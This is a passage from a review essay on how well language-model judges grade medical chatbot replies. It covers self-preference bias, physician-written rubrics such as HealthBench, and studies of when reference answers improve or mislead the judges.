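Hao and colleagues attribute GPT-4's preference for the chatbot to self-recognition, meaning that the model favours text from its own architecture. Their results better fit a preference shared across language models, because GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each scored the chatbot about 1.9 points out of 20 higher than the care team, and Gemini and Llama come from other companies. The results for GPT-4 are also contradictory, since a figure caption gives its average scores as 17.7 for the chatbot and 19.45 for the care team, the reverse of what the text reports.

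Pakull and colleagues' comparisons of discharge summaries also suggest that model judges prefer model-written text in general. Clinicians favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with ties in the rest, while the judge favoured the model's in 33.7%. All six judges leaned towards the model's text when the order of the two summaries changed, and the model that had written the summaries did not lean the furthest. Croxford and colleagues used only model-written summaries and found that GPT-4o and a Mixtral model did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with the evaluators, whichever model had written the summary.

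A general preference of this kind does most harm when a team asks whether a chatbot writes better replies than the team's own clinicians, and less when the team compares two chatbots, since both benefit. Access to the patient's record evidently didn't remove the preference in Hao and colleagues' study, though all four judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

### How physician-written rubrics work

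OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and its judge checks one criterion at a time. The technology news site TechRound reports that it has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, and that 262 physicians worked on the project. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions criteria for facts that a reply has to include and jargon that it should avoid. Meeting a criterion earns a reply up to 10 points, or loses it points if the criterion describes something harmful. The score is the reply's total points divided by the highest possible total.

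Take the chatbot that told a patient on warfarin to take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day with food. A physician might have written these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about other medicines, including blood thinners | 10 | No |
| States a daily limit | 5 | Yes |
| Advises taking the tablets with food | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends a dose without asking about other medicines | −6 | Yes |

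The reply earns 5 + 5 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.20. The judge needs no knowledge of warfarin to reach this score.

OpenAI's original judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Other teams have since used the same physician labels to check their own judges. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on 29,511 verdicts, each labeled by two to five physicians. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for a physician measured against the other physicians.

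This doesn't mean that Gemma grades better than a physician. In most of these cases only two physicians gave a label. When the two disagree, they score zero agreement with each other, but the judge is certain to match one of them. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). If there were exactly two physicians per case, a judge that contradicted them on about one in seven of the cases where they agreed would still have the same raw agreement with a physician as they had with each other:

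0.775 × 0.855 + 0.225 × 0.5 ≈ 0.775

The check also covers only a small part of the rubrics. All 29,511 verdicts concern 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, and judges can behave differently on those. When *MeditronFO* graded one model's replies with Gemma, the score on the general criteria was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's reported score with GPT-4.1. On the conversation-specific criteria, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1. The two judges' scores are not interchangeable, even though both judges had agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

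Newer benchmarks keep the method and put more work into the rubrics. For *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) includes a separate check of its judge on case-specific criteria. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. The judge passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. This test is fairly easy to pass, because with only three physicians the lower quartile is close to the lowest physician's score, and a smaller sample widens the confidence interval, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

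### Is a case-specific rubric a reference answer in another form?

One view is that the criteria amount to a reference answer, because the physician who writes them has already solved the case. The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, and many name drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. On this view, HealthBench and *ClinConsensus* support the first position, that a judge needs correct information from a person, and they provide that information as criteria instead of a reference answer.

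One argument for doing without a reference answer is that it is only one good reply, while a rubric sets requirements that many different replies can meet. *ClinConsensus* has both for every case but gives its judge only the case, the reply and one criterion. It also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. On average, an answer met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. A chatbot reply that closely matched a physician's answer could therefore do badly on the rubric, so comparison with a reference and grading by rubric don't measure the same thing. Many criteria also concern safety or communication in general, and only about 42% are unique to a single case.

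Whether a judge needs a reference answer depends on how the criterion is worded. "Gives no more than 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram" contains the answer, whereas "Gives a safe dose" leaves the judge to decide what dose is safe. The nine qualities in the PDSQI-9 are like the second criterion, and Croxford and colleagues' judge needed the patient's notes to apply them.

The distinction also affects how much expert time evaluation takes. A hospital can use the PDSQI-9 for every summary without writing anything new, but case-specific criteria need an expert for each case. *ClinConsensus* involved 141 physicians in writing its cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. Such rubrics avoid the need for a single correct answer, but they save little expert time compared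 with writing references.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had only general criteria. The judges (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini) decided whether replies to patients left out anything important. They had the question, the reply and a scale describing how serious an omission might be, but no reference answer or patient record. One data set, MedExpert, has 540 replies on which clinicians had marked omissions. The other has 1,281 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 labelled using physicians' criteria.

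The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges reached between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. Worked examples in the prompt led the judges to mark more replies as incomplete, but did not make them better at distinguishing incomplete replies from complete ones. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

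On MedExpert, the judges also wrote their own checklist for each question, using two similar HealthBench questions as examples. The AUC stayed at 0.50 or 0.51. On HealthBench, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when the judges used the physicians' own criteria. DeLucia and colleagues exclude the HealthBench result from their conclusions because it is partly circular, as GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the labels. The result still shows that different models apply a physician's list in similar ways. But a checklist seems to help only if the person or model writing it knows what matters in the case.

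A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. A clinician marked a reply about lifting weights in pregnancy incomplete because it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge also marked it incomplete, but because it gave no advice on when to stop exercising and did not mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Among all replies that a judge and the clinician both marked incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the chatbot would often fix something else and leave the omission that worried the clinician.

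GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, decided whether the reasons matched, so the percentages are approximate. They also need a human comparison, because two clinicians who read the same reply might name different omissions too. Such disagreement would make the judge's reasons less unusual, but still not a safe guide for revising replies.

### How agreement varies with the task

A scoping review of 49 studies by Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments. For complex reasoning, one passage of the review gives a range of 0.47 to 0.71, but another gives 0.90 as the upper end for diagnostic reasoning. These ranges combine different measures, so only their general order is informative. Some of the low figures also reflect how hard the task is for people. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests for language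 models, a panel of judges reached an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, while clinicians reached only 0.43 with each other.

Li, Li and colleagues, who reviewed 134 studies, kept the measures apart. The median was 0.83 for raw agreement and 0.78 for kappa, but only 13 and 10 studies contributed to these figures. The range was wide:

| Task | Measure | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating questions built from medical guidelines | Raw agreement | 0.96 |
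| Checking facts in summaries of hospital stays | Raw agreement | 0.89 |
| Rating mental-health counselling | Raw agreement | 0.73 |
| Matching biomedical terms to standard concepts | Raw agreement | 0.66 |
| Assessing the quality of medical images | Cohen's kappa | 0.88 |
| Grading the risk of errors in clinical text | Cohen's kappa | 0.67 |

Judges generally do best on narrow tasks that they can settle from the material they are given, such as checking whether a fact appears in the patient's record. They do worse when they have to supply medical knowledge or work out what a patient needs. This is consistent with the argument for judging without a reference answer, but neither review reports agreement separately for judges with and without one, so they cannot show how much a reference answer would have helped.

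The choice of expert standard can change the result as much as the task does. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues cite, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The choice of test items also matters. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, and 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

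## The case that a reference answer can mislead the judge

In Krumdick and colleagues' study, references that people had edited to be wrong misled judges, but an entirely true reference can also mislead a judge. In the ibuprofen case, the reference warns of bleeding and recommends paracetamol. A chatbot that gives the same warning but suggests cold packs and a call to the pharmacist may have given equally good advice, yet a judge that looks for paracetamol will not find it there. A reference may also omit facts that a correct answer contains, or contradict something the judge learned in training, in which case the judge may ignore the reference.

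### When the reference is one good answer among many

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of news summaries. They used FRANK, a public data set in which human annotators had marked whether each sentence of a summary was true to the article. FRANK also has a human-written reference summary for every article. The judge looked for errors in 632 sentences, about half of which contained one. They varied only what the judge received along with the summary.

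They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Added to the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged (false alarms) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
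| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge performed much better when given the article, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Also giving it a correct reference undid most of that gain, and with the reference alone it did no better than with neither. Two further runs of both conditions with a reference gave almost the same figures.

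This probably happens because two good summaries of the same article leave out different things. Suppose an article about a factory fire gives the number of people injured and the cause. The reference mentions only the injuries, and the candidate summary mentions only the cause. A judge that compares the two summaries finds no support for the cause and flags a true sentence. The judge had the article in its prompt and could have checked the sentence against it, but apparently it often relied on the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they did not test this explanation.

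On questions with a single right answer, the reference instead made the judge more accurate. The researchers gave the same judge correct and invented answers to 500 factual questions. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge had only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also had a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it had the reference answer instead of the passage. A judge can safely reject an answer that is missing from the reference on such questions, because the reference contains the only acceptable answer. Part of the gain comes from matching text. The share of invented answers that the judge caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

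A judge may also supply a misleading reference of its own. On the same factual questions, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question along with the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare the candidate answer against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a plausible explanation.

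These judges were too harsh without a reference, whereas Kranti and Vajjala's judges were too generous. The instructions probably account for some of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of error types to look for, and on the news summaries they counted any error that it raised in at least one of three runs. A judge told to look for errors will report more of them, including some that aren't real. Judges without references therefore often, but not always, give too much credit.

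#### A better judge did not replace the source

A more capable judge may not make up for the lack of both the article and the reference. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the worst judge with the documents did far better than the best judge without them. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.775 to 0.795 with the documents and from 0.565 to 0.587 without them.

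In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give a cost. A judge given only the reply flagged no error in three separate runs. When also given the passages, it flagged that one of them listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A stronger judge might be able to estimate typical building costs, but it could not check a claim about the passages without having them. Similarly, a judge would need the patient's record to check a discharge summary that lists no allergies, and a reference summary that doesn't mention allergies would not help.

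In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source, though false alarms rose slightly. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. For long patient records, selecting the relevant notes may therefore be a practical alternative to writing a reference.

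#### What false alarms can do, and how far the result extends

False alarms do more harm when a developer feeds the judge's comments back to the system for revision. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 1,080 responses to instructions such as length limits, using a judge that had not seen the instructions. Revising with the judge's comments lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while revising without any comments raised it to 87%. In more than half of the cases where a revision broke a requirement, the judge had wrongly reported that requirement as unmet. The researchers did not test a judge misled by a reference, but a judge that flags 70% of correct sentences would be a risky source of corrections.

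The finding on summaries rests on one collection of news articles and one judge model. A small language model, not a person, decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched a sentence the annotators had marked. The prompts were also identical except for the added material, so the judge probably had little guidance on how to use an incomplete reference. Such guidance might have prevented many of the false alarms.

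It is unknown whether the effect carries over to clinical summaries, but it may well, because Dua and colleagues could trace little of the content of physicians' discharge summaries to the earlier notes.

### When the reference leaves out correct answers

A question that seems to have one answer may have several acceptable ones, and the person who writes the reference may not think of them all. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, give the example of a question about where a river begins and ends, for which the reference contained only the end. A judge may treat the extra content in a complete answer as a mismatch.

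Feng and colleagues studied short answers to general-knowledge questions. On 624 answers that they used to develop their method, a judge that saw only the reference list rejected 66 correct answers and over-credited 5 wrong ones. Most of the mistaken rejections occurred where the list was incomplete. This judge was therefore nearly always right when it accepted an answer, but less reliable when it rejected one.

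Krumdick and colleagues could not have detected errors of this kind, because their annotators graded against the same references as the judges. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, on 998 new answers from a public data set. Two annotators labelled 400 of the answers without seeing any reference, and looked up the facts themselves. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the data set's own reference-based labels were correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

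Their remedy, FactForm, uses the reference first and looks elsewhere only if the answer doesn't match it:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using the question alone and writes a short note of the relevant facts. It never sees the candidate answer, so the answer cannot influence the search.
2. The judge compares the candidate answer with the references. A match earns full credit unless the answer also contains a serious error about the thing in question.
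3. If there is no match, the judge checks the answer against the note.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge generally falls back on its own knowledge, and the answer can earn at most partial credit.

On correct answers, FactForm's scores fell short of full marks by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for a simpler judge that used the references to mark answers correct or incorrect. On wrong answers, FactForm gave an average score of 0.07, and the simpler judge gave 0.03. FactForm's average across the two errors is lower, at 0.077 against 0.112. But if a hospital considers accepting a dangerous reply much worse than rejecting a good one, the judge that relied on references alone could be the better choice.

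Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching is "hard to beat" when references are complete and current. On answers that the data set had marked correct, the simple judge was more accurate than FactForm. The study's questions were short, factual and in English, and Wikipedia was the only outside source. A clinical version would need a source such as the hospital's own guidelines.

#### Why one-sided errors matter

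If a judge rejects correct answers at the same rate for every chatbot, a developer can still compare chatbots. But such one-sided errors can distort other decisions. For example, a developer may want to pass low-confidence answers to a clinician. Many systems output a confidence level with each answer, but it is often inaccurate, so developers adjust it using a set of graded answers.

In one of Feng and colleagues' cases, a system gave a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, which an adjustment would have lowered to 0.72. They compared the two confidences with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the confidence and 1 if the answer is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. With the right label, the penalty is 0 for the original confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted one. If the grader wrongly marks the answer incorrect, the penalties become 1.00 and 0.52, and the adjustment looks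 like an improvement.

In a pilot study with 141 test answers, the researchers chose confidence adjustments using labels from exact word matching, which had rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the adjusted systems withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than they would have with their original confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones. Exact matching is cruder than a language-model judge, and the effect was much smaller on a second set of questions. Still, a clinic using such a system would send many correct answers to its clinicians for review and gain little safety.

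#### A narrow reference about a drug

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) gives a medical example. One test question was "Can alprazolam lower blood pressure?" Alprazolam is a sedative prescribed for anxiety. The reference answer, based on research on emergency patients with very high blood pressure, stated that alprazolam lowered it as effectively as captopril, a standard blood-pressure drug.

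Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered yes. GPT-4.1-nano answered that doctors do not typically use or recommend alprazolam to treat high blood pressure. Each model answered ten times, and a judge with the reference scored every answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and safety. Gemma averaged 0.83 and GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.04. The more cautious answer received almost no credit, although it would help a patient who was thinking of taking a leftover sedative for high blood pressure.

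The judge was partly right, because the question was whether the drug can lower blood pressure and GPT-4.1-nano answered a slightly different one. But by giving the answer 0.04, the judge scored a reasonable warning as an almost complete failure. Buskila chose the case because it had the largest gap of its kind in the data set, and no clinician checked the judge's scores, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

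A reference worked much better on another question in the same study, about the genetic causes of an inherited bone disease. The reference named two genes, EXT1 and EXT2. GPT-4.1-nano named both and averaged 0.92, while a medical model named a different gene and scored 0. Older word-overlap measures ranked the wrong answer slightly higher. Here the reference gave the judge the exact fact it needed, and few, if any, other answers would have been acceptable.

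#### Surface overlap in Polish medical exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues looked more systematically at why judges and physicians disagree. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, they turned multiple-choice exam questions into open questions by removing the options, and used the official answer as the reference. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with medical experts at a kappa of 0.649.

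A senior physician then reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven other language-model judges, and set aside three because the official answer was out of date. Two patterns in the other 71 are especially relevant to references:

| What the candidate answer did | Cases | Experts' verdict | Judges' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a valid reading of the question that the exam had not intended | 20 | Accepted 19 | Rejected the same 19 |
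| Gave the expected answer but added something faulty | 14 | Rejected 14 | Accepted 14 |

Lasik and colleagues conclude that judges rely more than physicians do on surface overlap with the reference. As a result, a judge can reject a good answer that doesn't resemble the reference or accept a bad one that contains it. In medicine, the second error is more worrying, because a reply might name the right drug but recommend a harmful dose. Feng and colleagues found that a match with the reference was a reliable sign of correctness in short answers about general knowledge, but this finding applies less to longer medical answers, which have more room for mistakes that the reference doesn't mention.

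Some of the rejected answers were to questions that no longer had a single correct answer. Three had originally asked which of the listed statements was false. Without the list, any false statement is a correct answer, but the reference still contains only one.

The physician reviewed only cases in which the judges and an expert disagreed, so the counts don't measure how often these errors occur overall. Of the 20 alternative readings, 13 came from an expert whose labels the researchers later excluded because they differed from the other experts' on control questions. The other experts accepted all 7 remaining cases. All 14 cases with faulty additions came from experts whose labels the researchers kept, so that pattern is better supported.

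### When the judge ignores the reference

The judges discussed so far relied too much on the reference, but a judge can also rely on it too little. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training.

The researchers took questions from four public data sets and replaced each reference with a different answer. Some replacements came at random from other questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or number. GPT-5 wrote the others to be wrong but plausible. Each question had one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its reference should accept whichever candidate matches it and reject the other. The researchers measured how often 13 judges did so.

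For example, one question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference was Shere Khan, and the replacement was Bing Russell. A judge given the replacement should accept "Bing Russell", even though it is wrong, because its task is to compare the answer with the reference.

The table shows three judges' results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements.

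| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference | Accepted answers that matched the replacement | Rejected answers that contradicted the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing, because it rejected nearly every answer, as the last two columns show. It seemed to require an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B instead accepted more than half of the answers that contradicted the reference, because those answers were true. GPT-5 followed the replaced reference almost as well as the original.

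When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently compare a response with a reference, and had trouble only when the reference conflicted with their own answers.

#### What happens when a guideline changes

This matters in medicine because a judge's training data may predate the current guideline. Suppose a guideline has recommended for twenty years that people start a screening test at 50, and a revision lowers the age to 45. A hospital updates its references and uses an older judge to test its chatbot. If the judge behaves like GPT-4o, it may reject "45" because it conflicts with the training data and "50" because it conflicts with the reference, so the chatbot appears to fail whichever age it gives. If the judge behaves like Llama 3.3 70B, it may accept "50", and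 the hospital would not see that its chatbot is out of date.

The problem is probably worst when a reference contradicts long-standing advice. Lee and colleagues found smaller drops on questions whose answers change quickly than on those whose answers stay the same, perhaps because judges have weaker priors about facts that keep changing. A judge may therefore accept a new reference for this year's flu vaccine more readily than one that overturns decades of practice.

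But the experiment probably overstates the danger. A revised guideline is much more believable than a random replacement, and believable replacements reduced accuracy less. With these, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, which is still a large loss but less than half the loss with random replacements. The study also covers only short factual answers. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability does not solve the problem fits their comparisons of smaller and larger models within the Llama and Qwen families, but not their result for GPT-5, which lost only 2.3 percentage points. Judges stronger than GPT-5 are now available, and they may well follow references at least as closely. A hospital that runs a small or older model on its own computers has more reason for concern.

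Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it slightly with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had explicitly overruled the reference.

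#### Overruling is sometimes right

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error, which makes sense for testing whether judges follow instructions. In practice, a judge that overrules a mistaken reference protects the evaluation from that mistake, as GPT-4o sometimes did with Krumdick and colleagues' false references. However, a judge uses the same knowledge to reject a mistaken reference as to reject an updated one, and if that knowledge is out of date, it cannot distinguish the two.

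*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a paper on how models handle ambiguous questions, describes an unstaged case of a judge overruling its reference. The researchers checked 30 verdicts from a judge with a reference and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was based on the assumption that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge instead accepted a candidate answer explaining that the boy and girl in the story have no names. This counted as an error, but the researchers admit that the answer is hard to fault. The judges in the Polish study, by contrast, rejected valid alternative readings because they didn't match the key. One error in 30 also suggests that judges seldom overrule references in ordinary use, although 30 verdicts are too few for a precise estimate.

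### How defenders of references reply

People who favour references can accept all these results and still argue that the problem is how evaluators use references. One remedy is to give the judge several references, so a correct answer has more chances to match one. This should help with the knee-pain reply if one of the references suggests cold packs. But Feng and colleagues' judge already had a list of accepted answers for each question, and gaps in those lists caused most of its errors.

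Another remedy is to tell the judge how to use the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that earlier prompts with a reference did only modestly better than prompts without one because they gave the judge little guidance on using it. Its own prompts tell the judge to choose the answer that is closer to the reference in quality and content and still follows the user's request. These prompts did clearly better than the earlier ones, even on tasks without a single checkable answer. However, the judge was comparing two answers, and an instruction that helps it rank them may not help it decide whether a single reply is safe.

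The right instruction also depends on which failure the evaluator wants to prevent. Telling a judge to follow the reference strictly makes it less likely to overrule a reference based on a new guideline, but more likely to reject a valid alternative such as cold packs. Telling it that the reference is only an example has the opposite risk. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by specifying which parts of the reference are binding, which turns it into something close to a rubric. For example, the instruction could say that the reply must warn about bleeding and that paracetamol is one acceptable alternative.

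The simplest reply is to use references only for questions with one answer. Kumar and colleagues advise against using a reference as evidence on open-ended tasks, and their results and those of Feng and colleagues support this. On this view, the judge would use a reference to grade an answer about the dose of paracetamol for a 12 kg child, and the patient's notes to grade a discharge summary.

Sorting questions this way takes care. "Can alprazolam lower blood pressure?" looks like a yes-or-no question, but a good reply to a patient needs more than yes. The Polish exam questions each had one correct answer until the researchers removed the options. An evaluator therefore has to check the exact wording the chatbot receives and ask whether a competent physician could give a good answer that the reference doesn't contain.

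## How much does a reference answer improve the grading of medical outputs?

To measure what a reference adds, researchers have to grade the same outputs with and without it, then compare both sets of grades with clinicians' verdicts. At least three studies have done this for medical answers, covering patients' questions about rare diseases, photographs of skin conditions and wounds, and the reasoning behind answers to exam questions. In all three, a reference brought most judges closer to the clinicians, but the gain ranged from none to a rise from almost no correlation to a strong one. Much of this variation comes from differences in study design.

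### Patients' questions about rare diseases

Zhao and colleagues ran the cleanest of the three comparisons. Six language models scored 150 chatbot answers for accuracy. The two conditions used the same criterion and five-point scale, and differed only in whether the models were given a reference answer.

The three specialists scored answers from seven systems, including GPT-4, in random order and without the systems' names. Zhao and colleagues chose GPT-4's answers as references only after the scoring, so the specialists had no answer key, unlike Krumdick and colleagues' annotators. The references and the specialists' scores are still not fully independent, because Zhao and colleagues selected the answers that the specialists had rated highest.

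The table gives each judge's correlation with the specialists' scores. Phi is a correlation between two yes-or-no verdicts. To calculate it, Zhao and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as accurate and lower scores as inaccurate.

| Judge | Spearman's rho: no reference | With reference | Change | Phi: no reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.183 | 0.506 | +0.323 | 0.131 | 0.304 |
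| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.552 | +0.164 | 0.261 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.409 | 0.596 | +0.187 | 0.179 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.614 | 0.608 | −0.006 | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4 | 0.690 | 0.758 | +0.068 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | 0.700 | 0.727 | +0.027 | 0.415 | 0.500 |

The article gives two sets of reference-free correlations for the GPT models. Its text has 0.661 for GPT-4 and 0.662 for GPT-4o, while its table has the 0.690 and 0.700 shown here. The table is probably right, because both figures in the text fall outside the range of 0.667 to 0.731 that the two models showed across the article's four prompts, which include the one used for the main results. If the text is right, the gains would be 0.097 and 0.065, still well below those of DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama.

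Those three judges were weak without a reference and gained a lot from one, while the three that reached 0.6 without one gained little or nothing. With 150 answers, a correlation of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The margin for a change is narrower because both conditions use the same answers, but changes as small as GPT-4o's and Qwen3's could easily be due to chance.

The small gain for GPT-4 may also understate how much a reference can help. GPT-4 had written the references, so they gave a GPT-4 judge little information that it could not have produced itself. A specialist's answer might have helped more.

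The reference made little difference when the better judges ranked whole chatbots. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered the six remaining chatbots with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.867, a value that corresponds to one of the 15 pairs being in the wrong order. Qwen3 reached 0.867 with the reference and 0.966 without it. A team might manage without references if it only wants to know which chatbot is best, but references are more useful for deciding whether a particular reply is accurate.

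Correlations also don't show whether a judge scores too generously overall. The specialists' scores averaged 3.15 across the six chatbots. With references, GPT-4 averaged 3.05, but the four open-weight judges averaged between 3.28 and 3.77. Scores were further from the specialists' when Zhao and colleagues removed the references, so references reduced the judges' generosity but did not eliminate it.

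Even with a reference answer, GPT-4 made some serious errors, giving high scores to well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease works or whether it is inherited. GPT-4o was usually consistent over 50 repeated runs, but it gave one answer about hereditary risk, which the specialists had scored 5, a 5 in 52% of runs and a 1 in 34%. GPT-4 had written that answer, so if the references were the same as in the main test, GPT-4o was comparing the answer with itself.

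### Photographs of skin conditions and wounds

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) varied how many references the judge received. It used two sets of questions that patients had sent with photographs, DermaVQA for skin conditions and WoundcareVQA for wounds. Several doctors' answers to each question served as references. Three language models answered the same questions, and two practising doctors for each set rated the models' answers 0, 0.5 or 1.

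Two judges graded the models' answers with three, two, one or no references. Without references, a judge had the patient's question and the photographs. The figures below are for English. Each averages three correlations between a judge's scores and the doctors' overall ratings: Kendall's and Spearman's, which use ranks, and Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves.

| Questions | Judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
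|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | GPT-4o | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
| Skin | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.138 | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.414 |
| Wounds | GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Wounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.371 |

On skin questions, the first reference more than doubled GPT-4o's correlation and tripled Gemini's. It helped much less on wound questions. One plausible reason is that an answer about a rash depends mostly on the diagnosis, which a judge without a reference has to make from the photograph, while much wound advice, such as keeping the area clean and seeing a doctor if it swells, applies to many wounds.

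Adding more references steadily improved the grading of answers about wounds, but GPT-4o graded answers about skin slightly worse with each added reference. Yim and colleagues suggest that the skin references vary too much. Some came from an online forum, and the test set has 926 skin references for 100 questions, while each wound question has three. When references name different diagnoses, the judge has to choose between them. GPT-4o gave a score of 0 to an answer that suggested parapsoriasis and a visit to a dermatologist, partly because most references pointed to psoriasis.

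Even with references, these judges were still not good. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation on skin questions was 0.436 with one reference, compared with 0.727 in the rare-disease study. The gain from references may also be somewhat inflated, because the doctors who rated the answers could look at the references, though they were free to disagree with them.

The Chinese versions of the data can't show how much references help, because the test with fewer references covers only the English ratings. For the Chinese versions, a single rater with Chinese medical training scored how consistent each answer was with the references. Given the references, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 had average correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 with these scores. Testing with fewer references would have been hard to interpret in Chinese, because a judge without them could not know what the rater was comparing the answers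 with.

#### An expert's answer against other experts' answers

For the wound questions, Yim and colleagues also removed one doctor's answer from the three references and had GPT-4o grade it against the other two. They compared these grades with the ones GPT-4o gave its own answers, which it judged against all three.

| Language | Grader | Doctors' answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-4o with references | 0.55 | 0.61 |
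| English | Human experts | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | GPT-4o with references | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | Human experts | 0.98 | 0.66 |

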